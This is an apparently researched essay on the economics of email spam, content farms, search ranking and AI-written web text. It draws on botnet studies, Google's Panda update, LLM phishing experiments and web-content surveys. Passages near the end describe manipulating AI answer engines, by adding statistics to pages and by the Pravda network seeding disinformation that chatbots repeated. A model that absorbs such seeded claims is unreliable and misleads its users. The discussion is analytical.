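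By Rao and Reiley's measure, this campaign should have lost money. Sending 348 million emails at the botnet price would cost about $10,400, nearly four times the revenue, and the spammers probably had to give half of that revenue to the pharmacy. Kanich and colleagues suggest that Storm's operators were advertising the pharmacy themselves, so they would have paid nobody for delivery, and their main cost would have been the labour of a few programmers. The study's machines handled about 1.5 percent of Storm. Scaled up to the whole network, the campaign would bring in about $3.5 million a year, a decent income for a small team but one that would leave little margin if a new defence halved sales.

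### What spam cost everyone else

Rao and Reiley estimate that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. By these figures, spam cost other people about $100 for every dollar it earned. The revenue figure draws on the work of researchers who, like Kanich and colleagues, had observed spam operations from the inside. The cost figure combines the time people lose to spam that reaches them with what firms spend on servers and anti-spam software.

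The ratio is rough but probably too low, because it compares American costs with worldwide revenue, and revenue is more than the spammers' profit. The cost depends heavily on how much time people lose and what that time is worth. Spread over some 310 million Americans, $20 billion is about $65 each per year. At $25 an hour, that is 26 seconds a day, which is believable for an office worker but too high for a child. Even if the true cost were a quarter as large, spam would still be an extreme externality.

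### Filters, votes, blacklists and botnets

Early filters looked for words on a hand-written list. Learned filters, which spread in the early 2000s, compare spam with legitimate mail to find which words distinguish them. If "refinance" appears in 4 percent of spam and 0.1 percent of legitimate mail, and half of all mail is spam, a message containing the word is 40 times as likely to be spam as legitimate. If the message also mentions the recipient's employer, and that name is 20 times more common in legitimate mail, the odds of spam drop to 2 to 1. The filter combines many such clues and blocks the message if the odds pass a threshold.

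Spammers responded by misspelling the words that gave them away, adding harmless ones or sending the text as a picture. Storm's operators wrote templates with gaps, and the infected computers filled the gaps from word lists so that every email was different.

Webmail providers could also learn from their users' reports. A "report spam" button gives the filter fresh examples from millions of people, and a "not spam" button lets them correct its mistakes. But anyone can open a free account, and Rao and Reiley describe spammers who opened accounts, sent their own spam to those accounts and marked it as "not spam". Providers then had to work out which users' reports to trust, as well as which messages.

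A blacklist records the numerical internet addresses of machines that have sent spam, so a mail server can refuse a connection from a listed machine before it receives the message. By 2011, Yahoo was using blacklists to reject about 80 percent of the mail sent to it, according to Rao and Reiley. This takes far less computing than analysing every message, and rewording the message does not help the sender because the server doesn't judge the text.

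Spammers benefit from sending through machines with clean records, and botnets supplied thousands of them. Kanich and colleagues checked 40,864 of Storm's sending machines against one widely used blacklist and found that 81 percent appeared on it at some point. Most of these were already listed when the researchers first saw them receive orders, and half of those added later were listed within an hour and a half. But a blacklist protects only the servers that consult it, and many small mail domains, which together had a lot of users, seemed to have no effective defence.

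A botnet had only a few master servers, which made them a better target than the infected computers that sent its spam. Disinfecting those computers one at a time would not have stopped a botnet, and Storm's infected computers switched to another intermediary when one failed. In March 2011 Microsoft obtained a US court order and, with federal marshals, seized the servers that controlled Rustock, then one of the largest spam botnets. Rao and Reiley report that worldwide spam fell by about a third at the same time. The timing makes the takedown the most likely cause, but spam volumes also change for other reasons, such as a merchant closing down.

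Blacklists quickly made spammers' machines useless for sending, filters kept messages out of inboxes, and takedowns shut down the equipment spammers relied on. Sender authentication, by which a receiving server checks that a message really comes from the domain it names, also made it harder for spammers to exploit another domain's good reputation.

### What the CAN-SPAM Act changed

The main US law on spam, the CAN-SPAM Act, took effect in January 2004. It allows unsolicited commercial email but requires senders to identify themselves honestly, use truthful subject lines, give a postal address and let people unsubscribe. It also overrode many state laws, some of which were stricter.

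Companies with reputations to protect had good reason to comply, and the unsubscribe link became a normal part of marketing email. Prosecutors also won some convictions. But spam's share of email was far higher in 2007 than before the Act, so the Act did not stop bulk spam. Eaton and colleagues say this is because enforcement requires the sender and recipient to be under the same jurisdiction, and requires someone to identify the sender. A spammer who uses other people's infected computers can evade enforcement on both counts.

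The location of the machine that sends spam reveals little about jurisdiction. The *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026) by Răileanu and Luca covers a quarterly test of email filters run by the security publication Virus Bulletin. About two-thirds of the spam in the test came from US internet addresses, but the people behind it could be anywhere.

### Why a weak filter can produce more spam

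Filtering can increase the amount of spam, as Eaton and colleagues show with a simple model. A filter blocks each message with probability q, whatever happens to the others. The spammer sends n differently worded variants to each address, hoping that at least one gets through. The chance that all n fail is qⁿ. If a delivered contact is worth v to the spammer and each message costs c, the expected profit per address is

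(1 − qⁿ)v − cn.

A second delivered variant adds nothing, because the recipient has already had the chance to buy. An extra variant therefore pays only if the filter has stopped all the earlier ones. The best number of variants is

n = ln(−A / ln q) / ln q, where A = c/v,

as long as A is no more than −ln q. Otherwise the spammer does best to send nothing.

By Rao and Reiley's figures, v is $0.002, from a $50 profit per sale and one sale per 25,000 delivered contacts, and c is $0.00003, from the botnet price. A is therefore 0.015. With no filter, the spammer sends one message to each address.

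| Share of messages the filter blocks | Best number of variants | Expected number reaching the inbox | Spammer's profit per address, compared with no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 50% | 5.5 | 2.8 | 91% |
| 90% | 18.5 | 1.9 | 59% |
| 96% | 24.5 | 1.0 | 27% |
| 98% | 14.7 | 0.3 | 4% |
| Above about 98.5% | 0 | 0 | 0% |

(A real spammer cannot send half a message; in the version of the model with whole numbers, the best choices at 50, 90 and 98 percent are 6, 19 and 15.)

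When the filter blocks half the messages, one attempt often fails, and sending another variant costs very little compared with the value of reaching the recipient. So the spammer sends more, and the recipient ends up with nearly three times as much spam as with no filter. In this model, even a filter that blocks 95 percent of messages leaves slightly more spam in the inbox than no filter would. At 98 percent, each extra variant has a one-in-fifty chance of arriving, which barely justifies its cost. Above about 98.5 percent, even the first message costs more than it is likely to earn.

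As the blocking rate rises, the spammer's profit keeps falling, even while the volume rises. Eaton and colleagues assume that each new address costs more to find than the one before, so a less profitable spammer uses a shorter list. The total amount of spam can therefore start to fall before the number of variants per address does. A small charge per message would lower the blocking rate needed to end spam.

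The Storm botnet sent 348 million pharmacy emails to only 214 million different addresses, an average of 1.6 per address, which fits the idea of repeated attempts. The true average was probably higher, since the researchers saw only a small fraction of the botnet's instructions.

The model's least realistic assumption is that the filter evaluates each variant independently. A provider that recognises one variant can often block the rest by their shared link, and a blacklist stops everything from the same machine. Repeated attempts are then worth much less than the table implies, and a filter can end spam at a lower blocking rate. The assumption becomes more realistic if spammers can cheaply produce variants with nothing obvious in common, which language models are good at doing.

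### The price of the defence

Every filter blocks some mail that people want. Its false positive rate is the share of legitimate messages that it stops. Someone who receives 40 legitimate emails a day would lose one every 25 days at a rate of 0.1 percent, and one every two or three days at 1 percent. A provider can catch more spam by lowering the threshold for blocking, but it then stops more legitimate mail as well. Putting suspicious messages in a junk folder limits the damage if people look there, but mail never reaches that folder if the server refuses the connection.

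Blacklists can also block mail from uninfected computers that share an address with infected ones. The most active address that Kanich and colleagues saw was a shared gateway belonging to an academic network in North Carolina, with 19 infections behind it.

Spam defences cost providers money even when they work, because a server has to handle each attempted delivery before it can refuse it. Kanich and colleagues describe anti-spam protection as a multi-billion-dollar industry. Spam that gets through can disrupt everyone's email. Eaton and colleagues recount that in 2006, spam got past a New Zealand internet provider's filters and delayed email by 24 hours for tens of thousands of customers.

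Spam has probably also had the less visible effect of helping to concentrate email among a few large providers. Rao and Reiley report that the combined market share of the three largest webmail providers grew from 55 percent to nearly 85 percent. Free storage and easy access also drew people to large providers. But filtering favours size, because a provider with hundreds of millions of accounts sees a new spam campaign sooner, collects more user votes on what is spam and spreads the cost of its engineers over more users.

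People gained better filtering, but a few companies now decide which strangers can reach most inboxes. A new mail server has no record of sending legitimate mail, and neither does a spammer's new machine, so the server's owner has to persuade the large providers that it is legitimate. Unknown freelancers face a similar problem when they compete with established ones after cover letters stop being informative.

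### Spam written by language models

Spammers took up language models quickly. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (2025), Hao, Tran and colleagues worked with the security company Barracuda, which supplied the data, to study unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. According to Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025), AI had written 51 percent of the spam by April 2025. The share was 14 percent for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee for a payment.

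The researchers could not know for certain whether a person or AI wrote a given email, so they assumed that people wrote everything sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The share of those older emails that a detector flagged as AI-written gave them its false positive rate. They treat 51 percent as a conservative minimum for the AI-written share of their sample. However, the sample consists of emails that Barracuda caught, so the share could be higher among emails that got through if AI helps spam evade filters. Barracuda's customers may also not be typical of email users.

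The finding is about the share of spam written with AI, not the amount of spam sent. That share would have risen even if spammers had only run their old messages through a chatbot and sent no more of them. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. The AI-written emails were more formal and had fewer errors, but their tone was no more urgent than that of the others. In a Columbia University article by Wang (2025), *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, Hao concludes that attackers mostly use AI to improve their writing and have kept their old strategies.

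Barracuda also found groups of emails that looked like rewordings of one another, and suggests that attackers were testing which versions got past filters and drew more clicks. This resembles the repeated attempts in Eaton's model, but with better variants. Rewording is more worrying than correct spelling because it could stop providers from recognising one message and then blocking similar ones.

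Personalised messages change the economics more. Phishing emails try to trick people into giving up passwords or money, and "spear phishing" emails use details about the recipient to do it. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds on about 7,700 people as part of a university's security training. Generic emails got clicks from 3.9 percent of recipients, AI-personalised ones from 10.0 percent, and ones the researchers personalised by hand from 24.2 percent. The AI-personalised emails cost about $0.03 each.

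At three cents, a personalised phishing email costs a thousand times as much as a pharmacy email sent by botnet, so it needs a much higher return per message. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, estimate that it can get one. They value a successful attack at $136 and assume that 2.35 percent of clicks lead to one, a rate borrowed from ordinary online marketing for want of better data. Including about $16,000 for software development, they calculate that an attacker paying average world wages would break even at 9,878 targets.

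That calculation uses a click rate of 54 percent, from an experiment with 101 people in four groups. The participants had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails and did not know that the study was about phishing. With the 10 percent click rate that Czybik and colleagues measured, the same calculation gives a break-even point of about 70,000 targets. A criminal group could still target that many people, but one medium-sized company's staff list would not be enough.

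The higher cost also reduces the share of messages a filter must block to end the attack. With a 10 percent click rate and Heiding and colleagues' other values, a delivered email is worth about $0.32 to the attacker. At a cost of $0.03 per message, the required share under Eaton's model is about 91 percent, compared with 98.5 percent for pharmacy spam. But a filter has less to compare a message with when it is written for one person. Rewording an email may also cost less than three cents once the research on the target is done, which would raise the required share again.

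Filters have improved as well. Heiding and colleagues gave 381 emails to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and it classified 97.25 percent correctly without flagging any legitimate ones. That is encouraging, but the test was too small to establish a very low false positive rate. Even if all 381 emails had been legitimate, zero errors would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 0.8 percent. At that rate, a person who receives 40 emails a day would lose one about every three days.

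Cost also limits the use of language models as spam filters. Screening a thousand emails with the models in the study cost between $3 and $9, at least a hundred times what it costs to send a thousand through a botnet. Newer models may be cheaper for the same accuracy, but a provider would still be unwise to run every incoming message through one, because a spammer could then run up its bill for almost nothing. It makes more sense to remove most spam with blacklists and simple filters and use a language model only for the uncertain cases.

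Răileanu and Luca's review describes that remainder as of September 2026. The public test ran eleven products against phishing emails about invoices, bank accounts and subscriptions, none with a harmful attachment. The harmful content was several steps away, behind links that redirected visitors or looked innocent to an automatic scanner. A filter that judges only the wording would miss it, even if it recognises AI-written text well. Published results from such tests need some caution, because about half of the products in this round took part privately and their scores remain unpublished.

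### From the inbox to the open web

Cheap web content, like spam, costs less to make than to deal with, and its publishers also study each defence and adapt. The lesson from Eaton's model therefore applies to the web too. If a search engine removes half of a publisher's cheap pages, and another page costs a fraction of a cent, the publisher may make more of them. Defences have to push the expected return from a page below the cost of making it. Until they do, the number of pages can rise even while a defence is hurting the publishers.

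Email had advantages that the web lacks. People usually know whether they wanted a message, so a "report spam" vote is good evidence unless somebody is cheating. But a reader may be satisfied with a fluent but false article about a medicine, and a vote for it would train the system to favour false content. Spam also had to persuade somebody to buy a product or hand over a password, and only one in millions did, whereas a web page with ads can earn money as soon as someone opens it.

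Mail providers also had a fairly simple interest in blocking spam, since spammers paid them nothing and annoyed their users. A search engine or social network may sell the advertising on a page that was cheap to produce, or gain from the time people spend looking at it. Removing the page can therefore reduce the company's revenue, though it still has reason to keep its users happy.

Most importantly, nobody had to be paid to write the emails that people wanted. A colleague who writes to arrange a meeting doesn't earn money from readers, and will write however much spam is in the junk folder. Protecting people's attention was therefore enough to save email, but it would not have saved the newspaper's income in the invented town when quiz sites sold advertising for less.

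## What happened when content farms and search optimisation filled search results?

A cheap web page earns nothing until somebody finds it, usually through a search engine. Search engine optimisation (SEO) means shaping pages and links so that the pages rank higher in search results. It can help readers find good pages, but it can also raise the ranking of pages that nobody has checked for accuracy. In the late 2000s, publishers that critics called content farms built businesses on SEO, mass-producing cheap pages to attract search traffic and sell advertising.

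### Links as votes

A search engine follows links to find web pages, copies them and indexes their words. When someone types a query, it finds the matching pages and ranks them. The ranking largely determines what people see, because a common query matches far more pages than anyone will open. Ranking pages by their words alone is easy to exploit, since a page's owner chooses its words.

Brin and Page, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*, described a prototype called Google that also made heavy use of the links between pages. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998) explains how. A link counts as a vote for the page it points to, and a vote from a page with many votes of its own counts for more. Each page divides its rank evenly among the pages it links to. The rank of a page u is

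R(u) = c [Σ R(v)/N(v) + E(u)],

where the sum covers every page v that links to u, N(v) is the number of links on v, E(u) is a small amount of rank that u has whoever links to it, and c keeps the total constant. A computer starts with almost any set of ranks and repeats the calculation until they settle. The result is roughly the share of time that a "random surfer" would spend on each page, if the surfer kept clicking links at random and occasionally got bored and jumped somewhere else.

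In an informal test, a search for "University" on AltaVista, a rival search engine, returned random-looking pages, while a very simple engine that matched page titles and sorted the results by PageRank listed top universities. According to the paper, the average page people see is also better than the average page on the web, because they are unlikely to read the many poor ones. Cagé and colleagues later measured the same gap between supply and attention in French news.

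A link was good evidence of quality as long as the person who made it had nothing to gain. Once links moved pages up the search results, they were worth money. In one of the paper's examples, a page with a rank of 100 and two links passes on 50 through each, while a page with a rank of 9 and three links passes on 3 through each. One link from the prominent page is worth nearly 17 from the obscure one, so owners of prominent pages could sell links. People could also create pages just to link to their own sites, because every page has a little rank to pass on. According to the paper, a simple program could create huge numbers of such pages.

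*Google cuts its content farm subsidy* (Weintraub, 2011) reports that Google also penalised two large companies in February 2011, first the retailer J.C. Penney, whose SEO firm had apparently bought links, and then Overstock, which had got students to put links on their school websites. Google still treats buying or selling links for ranking as spam, but it allows paid links if the seller tags them as paid in the page's code. This is hard to enforce because an untagged paid link can look just like a sincere recommendation.

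### Demand Media's arithmetic

Demand Media, a Californian company that started in 2006, worked out what people were searching for and had somebody write it, so it did not need to deceive anyone about links. Before commissioning a piece, the company estimated how much revenue it would bring in (Poynter, 2009). Its software compared what people typed into search engines with what advertisers would pay to appear beside those words. Reason's *Where Can I Donate A Car In Dallas?* recounts that the software also checked how many pages already covered the subject, since an article on the fifth page of Google's results was not worth paying for. A second program then turned a phrase such as "shin splints" into a narrower topic that people wanted to know about, such as treating shin splints in horses.

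Freelancers wrote the articles, mostly for a how-to site called eHow. Demand Media had 13,000 freelancers by January 2011, according to *Demand Media IPO prospectus values company at $1.24 billion* (Los Angeles Times, 2011). Fortune (2010) put their pay at $5 to $15 an article, while *Analysts like Demand Media. Its writers?* (Mangalindan, 2011) put it at $15 to $20.

The table shows how few times such an article had to be read to cover its cost. It assumes that advertising brings in $10 per thousand readings, a round figure for illustration, and counts only the cost of producing the text.

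| Article | Cost | Readings needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| One of the ten North Carolina probation articles | $21,650 | about 2.2 million |
| eHow article by a freelancer | $15 | 1,500 |
| Article from an expensive language model | $0.07 | 7 |

According to the company's share filing, articles that eHow published in the third quarter of 2008 had earned an internal rate of return of 58 percent by June 2010. If the money came in at a steady rate, each dollar spent had brought back about $1.50 by then. The blog post Managing Greatness' *Demand Media* (2010), whose author worked for a competitor, suggests that the company may have picked its best quarter. It also notes that Demand as a whole lost $22 million in 2009, and would have lost more if it had not spread the cost of its articles over five years. Individual articles may well have made a profit, but the filing did not show that the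 whole business could.

Demand Media, which owned eHow, depended heavily on Google. About 60 percent of eHow's page views came from Google searches, and CBS News' *Demand Media IPO Filing Shines Harsh Light on Its Strategy* calculates that Google's advertising supplied about 58 percent of Demand's content revenue. Because Google sold many of the advertisements that eHow's readers saw, it stood to lose income by acting against the site, unlike a mail provider that blocks spam.

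There was also a real argument for leaving eHow alone. Demand's chief executive, Richard Rosenblatt, said the company filled gaps where Google lacked good content. In Search Engine Land's *Demand Media’s IPO*, Danny Sullivan thought plenty of its articles were helpful. But he also found three eHow articles on how to apply for a credit card online, two of them with the same title. A reader needed only one, and the others seemed to exist only to catch slightly different searches.

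Investors were enthusiastic at first. Demand Media went public in January 2011, and its market value soon passed $2 billion, briefly exceeding that of the New York Times Company, according to a Variety article quoted by The Domains (2013).

### Panda

On February 24, 2011, Google announced a ranking change that noticeably affected 11.8 percent of US queries. The change, later known as Panda, was meant to lower the rankings of sites that were not very useful or copied from others, and to raise the rankings of sites with original research and reporting. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) gives one piece of evidence that it worked. A week before the announcement, Google had released a browser extension that let people block sites from their own results. Panda did not use data from the extension, yet it addressed 84 percent of the several dozen sites that people blocked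 most.

That is good evidence that Panda demoted sites people disliked, but it does not show whether those sites were inaccurate, since a false page may not annoy anyone. It also does not count the sites that Panda demoted but nobody had blocked, so it gives no false positive rate.

eHow, the best-known content farm, was not hurt by Google's Panda update at first. Weintraub (2011), in *Who got knocked in Google’s algorithm update?*, reported that eHow's score from Sistrix, a company that tracks search rankings, rose from 270 to 310, while competitors such as Mahalo fell. On April 11, Google revised Panda and extended it to English-language users worldwide. Singhal (2011), writing for Google, explained that the revision affected more little-visited sites and, in some cases, used data on which sites people blocked. It affected only about 2 percent of US queries, but Search Engine Land's *Panda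 Update* reported that eHow's Sistrix score fell by 66 percent.

Readership fell less than the Sistrix score did. Sistrix scores a site by its position for a sample of searches, and a site with articles on hundreds of thousands of obscure subjects gets much of its traffic from searches outside any sample. Demand reported that search referrals fell by 20 percent and eHow's page views by 12 percent. Benton Institute's *Demand Media's eHow Learns Hard Lessons* cites figures from the audience-measurement firm comScore that show US visitors falling by about a third, from 70.5 million in March 2011 to 46.3 million in September 2013. Some of that drop was presumably because the company was also publishing less.

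The reduction in publishing may be Panda's most important effect. Demand had once offered its freelancers tens of thousands of assignments a day. By November 2011, those who spoke to Mangalindan were seeing about 500, and sometimes as few as 150. One former newspaper editor got up at midnight each day and waited at her computer for hours, hoping a new title would appear. By December 2013 the company was worth about a quarter of its peak, although its revenue had kept growing for some time after Panda.

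Demand's own figures suggest that it cut back because new articles would barely pay for themselves in their first two years. If a third fewer people read an article, its return over that period falls from $1.50 to about $1 for each dollar spent. Panda could therefore make many eHow articles not worth commissioning without removing the site from search results. In Eaton's model of spam, senders stop at the same threshold, when the expected return falls below the cost.

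The same penalty would have little effect on a publisher who uses a language model. An article that cost seven cents to produce and earned as much as the eHow ones would stay profitable until Google removed more than 99 percent of its readers. In practice it would earn much less, because other publishers could make the same article just as cheaply and would split the readers. Even so, Google would need a far harsher penalty to stop production at such a low cost.

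Panda also hurt sites that were not content farms. Search Engine Land was surprised that the April losers included a well-regarded site that many parents use for information on schools. Online shops suffered if they used the same product descriptions as other sites. One Way Furniture, a Long Island retailer, responded by paying a freelancer $1 each for new descriptions, which she wrote at a rate of 20 an hour (Poynter, 2011). The old descriptions were not original, but the shop sold real furniture, and the penalty led it to buy more cheap text.

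Google made no manual exceptions for sites that complained, though it promised to consider their feedback. When Google extended Panda to other languages in August 2011, the change affected 6 to 9 percent of queries in most of them. Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) says that the company's evaluations showed better results across the board. Google did not publish those evaluations, so the evidence that Panda improved search is mainly Google's own statements, the blocking data and the decline of eHow.

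### A year of product searches

*Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2024) tracked 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils" on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. The researchers, based in Germany, collected the top 20 results in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from October 2022 to September 2023. They got Google's results through Startpage, a privacy service that passes them on. The study is the best measurement of search results in that period because it followed the same searches through eleven substantial updates to Google's ranking.

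Product reviews are a hard test for search engines because many contain affiliate links, which earn the site a commission when a reader clicks through and buys something. A page can therefore profit from recommending products that nobody has tried. The researchers counted these links and measured how repetitive the text was. For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that ranks pages only by their words, and examined ClueWeb22, a collection of popular web pages.

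| Where the pages came from | Pages with affiliate links | Pages that looked like reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Google, through Startpage | 29% | 54% |
| Bing | 42% | 59% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 59% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 39% |
| ClueWeb22 as a whole | 2.35% | 7% |

Google is not to blame for most of the gap between 29 percent and 2.35 percent. Someone who searches for the best headphones wants reviews, and reviews often carry affiliate links. If affiliate links rose in proportion to the share of reviews, Google's figure would be about 18 percent with ClueWeb22 as the baseline and about 25 percent with ChatNoir. Google returned modestly more affiliate pages than that, and Bing's excess was much larger.

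The researchers also sorted the most frequent sites by hand. Of 45 sites on Google, they judged seven to be review farms and four to be spam. Only one was a specialist site with serious product tests. On Bing, they judged nine sites to be review farms and 14 to be spam. Poor sites were hard to distinguish from acceptable ones, and the two people sorting them disagreed on about a quarter at first.

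Pages near the top of the results had more affiliate links, longer text and more repetitive wording than those lower down. These patterns are very strong when averaged over millions of results but are little help in judging any one page. An affiliate link does not make a review dishonest. The researchers did not check whether the recommendations were accurate or record what people clicked.

Google's updates had an effect over the year. Spam sites usually disappeared quickly, and review farms often dropped out after an update, at least for a while. The number of affiliate links on the most link-heavy pages fell after the updates of September 2022, February 2023 and April 2023, but rose gradually between them. On Bing, the number fell by almost 70 percent between February and August 2023, from a much higher starting point. However, the vocabulary of the pages grew steadily less varied in all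 three engines. Bevendorff and colleagues conclude that the updates help only for a time, and that search engines seem to be losing to spammers.

Google replied that headlines had reported the opposite of what the study found. In a statement reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, it quoted the researchers' remark that its results "seem to have improved to some extent". Google counted two spam sites at the start of the chart of the most common sites and one at the end. This correction to the headlines is fair, and it is compatible with the finding that each update wore off. Results can improve over a year if each update removes slightly more spam than returns before the next, but Google has to keep making updates to maintain the improvement.

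The study ended before Google's reviews update of November 2023. Search Engine Land's *New research study asks if Google Search is getting worse* notes that Google planned to stop announcing such updates after that one, so researchers would find it harder to link later changes in the results to Google's actions.

### Mass-produced pages and rented reputations

Bevendorff and colleagues noticed that magazines were the most common newcomers among the sites that appeared most often in Google's results. Many had added a section of weak product reviews to a site that had earned its ranking with other content. Other publishers bought abandoned websites and filled them with new material to benefit from the existing links to those sites.

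In March, Google (2024) announced rules against three ways of manipulating search rankings: mass-producing pages, reusing expired web addresses, and placing other companies' material on a trusted site. The first rule applies to unoriginal content of little value "no matter how it's created", and a publisher may use a language model if the pages help readers. This is sensible, but Google then has to judge a page's purpose and value, which is much harder than recognising how somebody made it.

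The rule on borrowed reputation caused more trouble. Google's examples include a medical site that hosts a page about the best casinos. The casino page benefits from links that other people gave the site for its medical articles, so the practice resembles buying links, except that the buyer rents space on the site. Google tightened the rule in November 2024 and enforced it with manual actions, in which a reviewer at Google demotes part of a site. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warned that moving the material to another trusted site would not necessarily solve the problem, because the material could then be borrowing that site's reputation.

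News publishers objected that sponsored sections and shopping reviews are an ordinary part of their income. The European Commission took up the complaint on November 13, 2025, under the Digital Markets Act, the European Union's law on very large online platforms. It said the policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites", according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). Google called the inquiry misguided. A breach of the Act can cost a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. (The €890 million in fines that the Commission imposed on Google in July 2026 concerned other conduct.)

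*Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Google decided to settle the matter by ending these manual demotions for users in the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein from August 30, 2026. The same page can now rank differently depending on where the reader is. Under Google's current rules, a reviewer can still decide that a section does not really belong to the site. For users outside those countries, Google may then demote the section's pages. For users in those countries, Google may instead treat the section as a separate site, so that a medical site's casino pages compete with other casino pages without help from its medical articles.

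The European version seems better suited to the problem. It removes the borrowed reputation without adding a penalty, so a mistaken decision should do less damage. But it also gives publishers less reason to refuse such material, since the worst outcome is that a rented section has to rank on its own.

Neither version removes the underlying conflict between attention and funding. Suppose a local newspaper rents out a coupon section for $40,000 a year and spends the money on a reporter. Demoting the section clears some weak pages from the search results, but the town may also lose its reporter. Under its guidance, Google is unlikely to act against a coupon section that the newspaper helps to edit and links to from its home page, but likely to act against an unsigned article about cannabis oil that was copied from a seller and isn't linked from any menu. These distinctions are reasonable, though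 they favour publishers with enough staff to edit their advertising.

### Optimising for AI answers

AI answer engines, which include chatbots with web search and the AI summaries above Google's results, combine several pages into one reply. A publisher who wants to influence that reply needs the system to select its page and rely on it, even if nobody opens the page. Aggarwal, Murahari and colleagues (2024), in *GEO*, found that adding quotations, statistics and citations to a page could raise its visibility in such answers by up to 40 percent, while repeating keywords did little. This is encouraging if the statistics are real, but a language model can invent them at almost no cost, so a system that rewards statistics without checking them will fail as the cover letters did.

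On May 15, 2026, Google clarified that its spam policies also cover attempts to manipulate its AI answers. This added no new rules, according to PPC Land. The existing rules may not fully suit AI answers, because demotion moves a page down a list that people read from the top, but an answer engine may use a page from much lower down if it is the only one that addresses the question.

That possibility is central to a dispute over the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages and attract few human readers. NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, and reported in March 2025 that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. It concluded that the network was flooding the web to influence AI systems, a tactic known as "LLM grooming".

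In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) tested four chatbots and found a much lower rate, with about 5 percent of answers repeating disinformation. Another measure, references to a Pravda site, came to 8 percent of answers. These answers usually debunked or questioned the site's claims, or responded to a narrow question that few reliable sources had covered. The researchers attribute the references mainly to these gaps in coverage, known as data voids, rather than to successful manipulation.

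The two sets of figures conflict less than they appear to, because NewsGuard asked only about claims that the network was already promoting, and some of its questions assumed the claim was true or asked for help spreading it. Its result shows how chatbots can fail on such questions, but it is a poor estimate of what an ordinary user would see. The lower figures also come from a small set of questions, and newer chatbots have since replaced those used in both tests.

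The explanation based on gaps is more convincing for answers that cite a Pravda page, because the system must have found that page in a search. It does not rule out a deliberate strategy, since Demand Media's software also looked for subjects that few other pages covered, and a propagandist who invents a story has the subject to themselves until somebody writes a correction. Switching off web search would help distinguish between the explanations. If a chatbot still repeated the claims, they had probably entered its training data, and removing the network from search results would not be enough. If it stopped, the remedy would be closer to ordinary search ranking: publishing an accurate page on the claim, or having the chatbot decline to answer when it finds only sources with a poor record.

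## How much online text is machine-written, and how much of it reaches readers?

Estimates of how much of the web is machine-written range from about a tenth to a half. Most of the studies use Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that saves copies of publicly accessible web pages roughly once a month. All of them rely on detectors, programs that use a text's wording to predict whether a language model wrote it. Detectors are sometimes wrong, but the estimates differ mainly because the studies count different things.

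### Five measurements

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, leaving out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. They used snapshots from before 2022 to measure how often their detectors wrongly flagged human writing, then corrected for those errors and for the AI text that the detectors missed. They estimate that 24 percent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 33 percent for pages only in English and 17 percent for pages with no English, though the second figure is much less certain.

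In the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 snapshots. In the July 2026 sample, 10 percent of pages showed significant signs of AI writing or editing. Among pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release, the share was 35 percent.

*DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) counted machine-written sites instead of pages. It examined 15 pages from each of 117,069 English-language sites and counted a site as machine-written only if a model had written most of its prose. This was true of 7.3 percent of all the sites and 20.9 percent of those that first appeared in the data between January and July 2026.

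The other two studies looked only at new material. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used the Internet Archive's earliest copies of web pages, with one page per site, and found that by mid-2025 AI had written or helped to write about 35 percent of newly published English-language sites. Graphite, a digital marketing agency, studied 55,400 English articles with publication dates for *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. It found that about half of the articles from the first quarter of 2026 were mostly AI-written, much the same share as a year earlier.

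| Study | What it counted | Date | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age | July 2026 | 10% |
| He and Govindan | New English sites, mostly AI-written | January–July 2026 | 21% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age, in any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | 35% |
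| Dolezal and colleagues | New English sites | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles, mostly AI-written | January–March 2026 | 50% |

### Why the figures differ

Pew's two figures differ mainly because one covers all the pages in its sample and the other covers only the new ones. A page last changed in 2015 cannot contain ChatGPT's writing, but it still counts in a sample of the whole web. The figures are consistent if about 29 percent of the sampled pages are newer than ChatGPT, because 35 percent of 29 percent is 10 percent. If the detector also wrongly flags 1 percent of the older pages, as it seems to have done in samples from before ChatGPT, the share of newer pages only has to be about 26 percent.

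The AI share among all new web pages could be well above or below 35 percent, which is an estimate for pages that carry a publication date. According to Pew Research Center's methodology, only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry one, and they are not a random selection. Blogs and news sites, for example, probably date their pages more often than shops do.

Estimates of how much online text is machine-written depend on whether they count sites or pages. He and Govindan found one group of 18 machine-written sites with more than 290,000 posts in total, so the group could add far more to a count of pages than to a count of sites.

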